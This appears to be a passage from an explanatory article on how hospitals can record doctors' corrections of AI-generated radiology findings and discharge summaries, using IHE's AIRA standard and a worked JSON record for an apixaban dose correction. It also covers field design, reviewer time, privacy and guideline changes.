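The relevance codes don't make up for the missing severity field, because they don't apply to rejected results. A false tumour and a harmless speck are both recorded only as "rejected". IHE lists severity levels for rejections as an open question. It expects that developers, regulators and hospital quality staff might want them, but considers them "not particularly useful for imaging physicians", who would have to fill them in.

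"Unable to assess" is the only way to express doubt, so "rejected" could mean 70% sure or 99% sure.

Kämmerer and colleagues aimed to keep the form short. They described avoiding excessive complexity as a key challenge because radiologists have little time.

IHE acknowledges that the use of these assessments for retraining AI models "is limited" without additional processes. AIRA doesn't define how a hospital should ensure the ratings are correct. If a radiologist wrongly rejects a real nodule, the record looks the same as a justified rejection, and a model trained on it would learn to miss such nodules.

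Unmarked findings are another problem. When a hospital uses AIRA to monitor performance, reviewers document the errors and every other finding automatically counts as accepted, including any errors the reviewer overlooked. AIRA also doesn't specify what to do when two assessments conflict. Before using the data for training, a hospital would need to separate explicit approvals from automatic ones and have a way to check a sample of the ratings and settle disagreements.

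### Is anyone using it?

AIRA was still at the trial stage in August 2026, with no revision since June 2025, according to IHE's *Radiology (RAD) Domain*, the official list of its radiology standards. In February 2026, the responsible IHE committee judged it "Too New" to advance. AIRA was the topic of the AI track at a European test event in 2025, according to slides by Kammerer (2025), but the committee's notes include no test results for it. Thirteen vendors tested a related standard, AI Results, between 2022 and 2025, according to the same notes. AIRA is a useful example of how to structure a correction record, but there is little evidence yet of how well it works in a hospital.

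IHE's *AI Results* specifies how systems store and display an AI's findings. In the 2022 revision, IHE left open how an algorithm should encode its confidence, answering the question with "Don't know". Doctors wanted confidence levels to help them filter and prioritise findings, but the terms "confidence", "certainty" and "probability" had no clear definitions. Some users took precise scores too literally, and one suggested solution was to show only "certain" or "uncertain".

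The 2022 revision also left out feedback from clinicians, though IHE called it "really important". In its notes, the committee suggested that a future standard might need comment fields for the reviewer's rationale and caveats. It also noted that accepting a finding for a patient's report may differ from accepting it as a successful result for validating or training the AI. For example, a radiologist might correctly leave out of the report a tiny, harmless cyst that the AI was right to detect. AIRA's relevance codes now record that distinction, but the comment fields are still missing.

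### A record for the apixaban correction

AIRA covers only DICOM files, so a hospital that wants to record edits to an ordinary discharge summary needs another format. The example below uses JSON, a common text format for structured data, to record the correction for the 84-year-old woman who weighs 52 kg. The identifiers, dates and times are invented.

```json
{
  "input": {"chart": "chart-7781-v4", "prompt": "discharge-v12"},
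  "model": "summary-model-3.1",
  "draft": "summary-559-draft",
  "final": "summary-559-signed",
  "reviewer": {"id": "R17", "role": "hospital doctor"},
  "active_seconds": 95,
  "category_list": "errors-v3",
  "edits": [{
    "id": "E1",
    "line": "medication-3",
    "context": "apixaban 5 mg twice daily",
    "start": 9,
    "end": 13,
    "original": "5 mg",
    "corrected": "2.5 mg",
    "category": "wrong dose",
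    "severity": "major"
  }],
  "reasons": [{
    "explains": ["E1"],
    "text": "Aged 84 and weighs 52 kg, so she meets two of the three criteria for the lower dose",
    "guideline": "FDA apixaban label, copy saved 2026-11-02"
  }],
  "confidence": [{
    "about": "E1",
    "question": "Will a pharmacist who checks the full chart find that 5 mg is wrong?",
    "probability": 0.97,
    "asked": "after seeing the draft"
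  }],
  "other_items": {
    "confirmed": ["medication-1", "medication-2"],
    "shown_only": ["history", "follow-up"]
  },
  "adjudications": [{
    "about": "E1",
    "role": "pharmacist",
    "verdict": "5 mg wrong, 2.5 mg right",
    "saw_first_review": false,
    "date": "2026-11-04"
  }]
}
```

The doctor doesn't have to type most of this. The table shows why each field is there and who can fill it in.

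| Field | Needed for | Filled in by |
|---|---|---|
| Chart and prompt version | Checking what the model knew when it wrote the draft | Software |
| Model version | Comparing models, and choosing the reference model for DPO | Software |
| Draft and signed summary | Fine-tuning and preference pairs | Software |
| Span, original and corrected text | Training on the part that changed | Software, from the edit |
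| Category | Counting types of error | Software suggests, doctor confirms |
| Severity | Fixing dangerous errors first and giving them more weight in training | Doctor, or written rules for common errors |
| Reason | Working out when the same correction applies | Doctor |
| Link from reason to edit | Matching each explanation to the right change | Software, if she writes the reason beside the edit |
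| Guideline version | Finding corrections to recheck when a rule changes | Software, once she selects the guideline |
| Confidence | Measuring calibration and creating soft labels | Doctor |
| Confidence question and timing | Interpreting the percentage | Software |
| Reviewer's ID and role | Tracking calibration and judging expertise | Software |
| Active time | Comparing the cost of different forms | Software |
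| Items left unchanged | Separating approved text from text that nobody checked | Doctor confirms, software logs what was on screen |
| Later adjudication | Finding out whether the correction was right | Second reviewer |

### The details that matter

The record should include the **chart version** the model used. Suppose the chart listed the patient's weight as 63 kg when the model wrote the draft, and a nurse entered the correct weight of 52 kg an hour later. With normal kidney function, 5 mg would have been the right dose for the earlier weight. The doctor's correction is right for the patient, but the model made no mistake with the information it had. If a developer pairs the correction with the old chart, the model may learn to reduce the dose for patients who need the full amount. Storing the chart version lets developers detect such cases and either leave them out or pair the corrected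 summary with the updated chart.

**The position of the error.** The numbers 9 and 13 mark where "5 mg" starts and ends in the line, counting characters from zero. They become wrong if somebody adds a word earlier in the line, so the record also includes the surrounding text. The World Wide Web Consortium's Web Annotation Data Model (2017), a general standard for attaching notes to documents, supports identifying a passage by its character positions or by quoting it with the words before and after it. The standard has no built-in fields for severity or for the probability that a correction is right, but developers can add their own.

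**The full texts.** A common format for preference data has only three fields: the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer. Software can create these from the chart, the signed summary and the draft in the JSON record, but it can't recover the doctor's reason or confidence from the three fields. A hospital should therefore keep the full record and generate training files from it.

**The record should link each reason to the edits it explains.** If the doctor also changes the dose in the patient instructions, that edit becomes E2, and the same reason can list both edits. If she also corrects a misspelt ward name, that edit needs no reason, and the link prevents software from attaching the explanation about age and weight to it. Without such links, a developer has to guess which comment led to which change, as the HelpSteer3 team did. If the doctor asked the model to make a change,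 the record also needs her instruction.

**Items left unchanged.** The doctor actively confirmed two other medications, but the history and follow-up plan were only displayed on her screen. Display is weak evidence that she read them, so the record should list them separately. In AIRA's terms, the two medications would be "accepted" and the rest "unassessed". Information missing from the AI's output also needs an entry, such as an edit with an empty "original" field and the new text under "corrected".

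**Later adjudication.** The record should keep both the doctor's verdict and the pharmacist's later one, because measuring her calibration requires both. The record also shows that the pharmacist hadn't seen the first review, which makes his verdict more independent. Her 97% confidence should be scored only against his verdict on 5 mg.

### How much time would it take?

Suppose a doctor reviews 12 summaries a day and makes five edits in each. If she needs 30 seconds per edit to record its category, its severity, her reason and her confidence, she spends an extra half hour a day on the 60 edits. If the software asks for these details only when she changes a dose, and she changes one dose in each of three summaries, she spends an extra 90 seconds. The software can still store the text, model version and chart version for every edit automatically.

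Fields filled in automatically can be wrong. A program can detect that a number before "mg" has changed and suggest "wrong dose", and a busy doctor may accept the suggestion even when the problem is that the line names the wrong drug. Active time is also hard to measure. A timer that runs whenever the draft is open includes time when the doctor has been called away, while one that stops when she isn't using the mouse or keyboard may leave out careful reading.

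Software should not present a guess as the doctor's own reasoning. A language model could draft a plausible reason from the chart, such as the patient's age and weight, when the doctor actually lowered the dose because of another drug. If she approves a drafted reason, the record should show that the model wrote it.

### Whose private information is in the record?

Correction records contain sensitive information about patients, even without their names. AIRA's status records include personal and clinical details, and IHE strongly recommends that hospitals log who uses the data. Developers and regulators may be able to use summary statistics without patient details. But to find out why a model failed on a particular case, they may need the record and the original input, and IHE writes that hospitals would have to anonymise both.

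Free text is harder to anonymize. A doctor might write, "Her daughter, who runs the village bakery, says she has been halving her tablets." People in the village would recognize the patient even with names removed, but deleting the whole sentence could remove the reason for the correction. Fixed fields are easier to check, though a rare diagnosis or an exact date can also identify someone.

Removing every personal detail can make the reason for a correction useless. "Aged [removed] and weighs [removed]" doesn't explain the lower dose. A shared version could use "aged 80 or over and weighs 60 kg or less", which keeps the facts that matter under the current label.

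The records also include the doctor's confidence, speed and later verdicts, which together amount to a performance file. She may answer less honestly if she thinks her manager will use it to judge her. AIRA requires the name of the person who verified the results. For training a model, the doctor's role and a coded ID are usually enough, and the hospital can keep the list linking codes to names separately.

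Hospitals also have to decide how long to keep rejected drafts. If a draft with a wrong dose stays visible, another doctor could mistake it for a current instruction, but deleting the draft removes half of the preference pair. AIRA hides the original from ordinary users, which avoids that confusion and keeps the data.

### What happens when a rule changes?

A doctor's correction can become wrong after it is made. If a new label lowered the weight limit for the smaller dose of apixaban from 60 kg to 55 kg, the correction for the 52 kg patient would still be a good example. A correction for an 84-year-old who weighs 58 kg and has normal kidney function would not, because she would now meet only one criterion.

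The guideline field lets a hospital find every correction based on the old label, and the exact weights then show which ones still apply. The shared version gives the weight only as "60 kg or less", which wouldn't be precise enough, so the hospital needs to keep the original reason in a protected copy. Somebody also has to trace any rules or trained models that used the outdated corrections, which requires a list of the records that went into each rule or model.

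Category names change too. IHE's 2022 revision of AI Results describes the switch between two generations of codes from SNOMED, a large vocabulary of medical terms, as particularly challenging because new systems had to work with data from old ones. An error list is much smaller, but the same problem can arise if a hospital splits "wrong dose" into "dose too high" and "dose too low". The version number in the record shows which list the doctor used. Software could assign the new category to the apixaban correction by comparing 5 mg with 2.5 mg, but if a record contained only a category, someone would have to look up the original summary.
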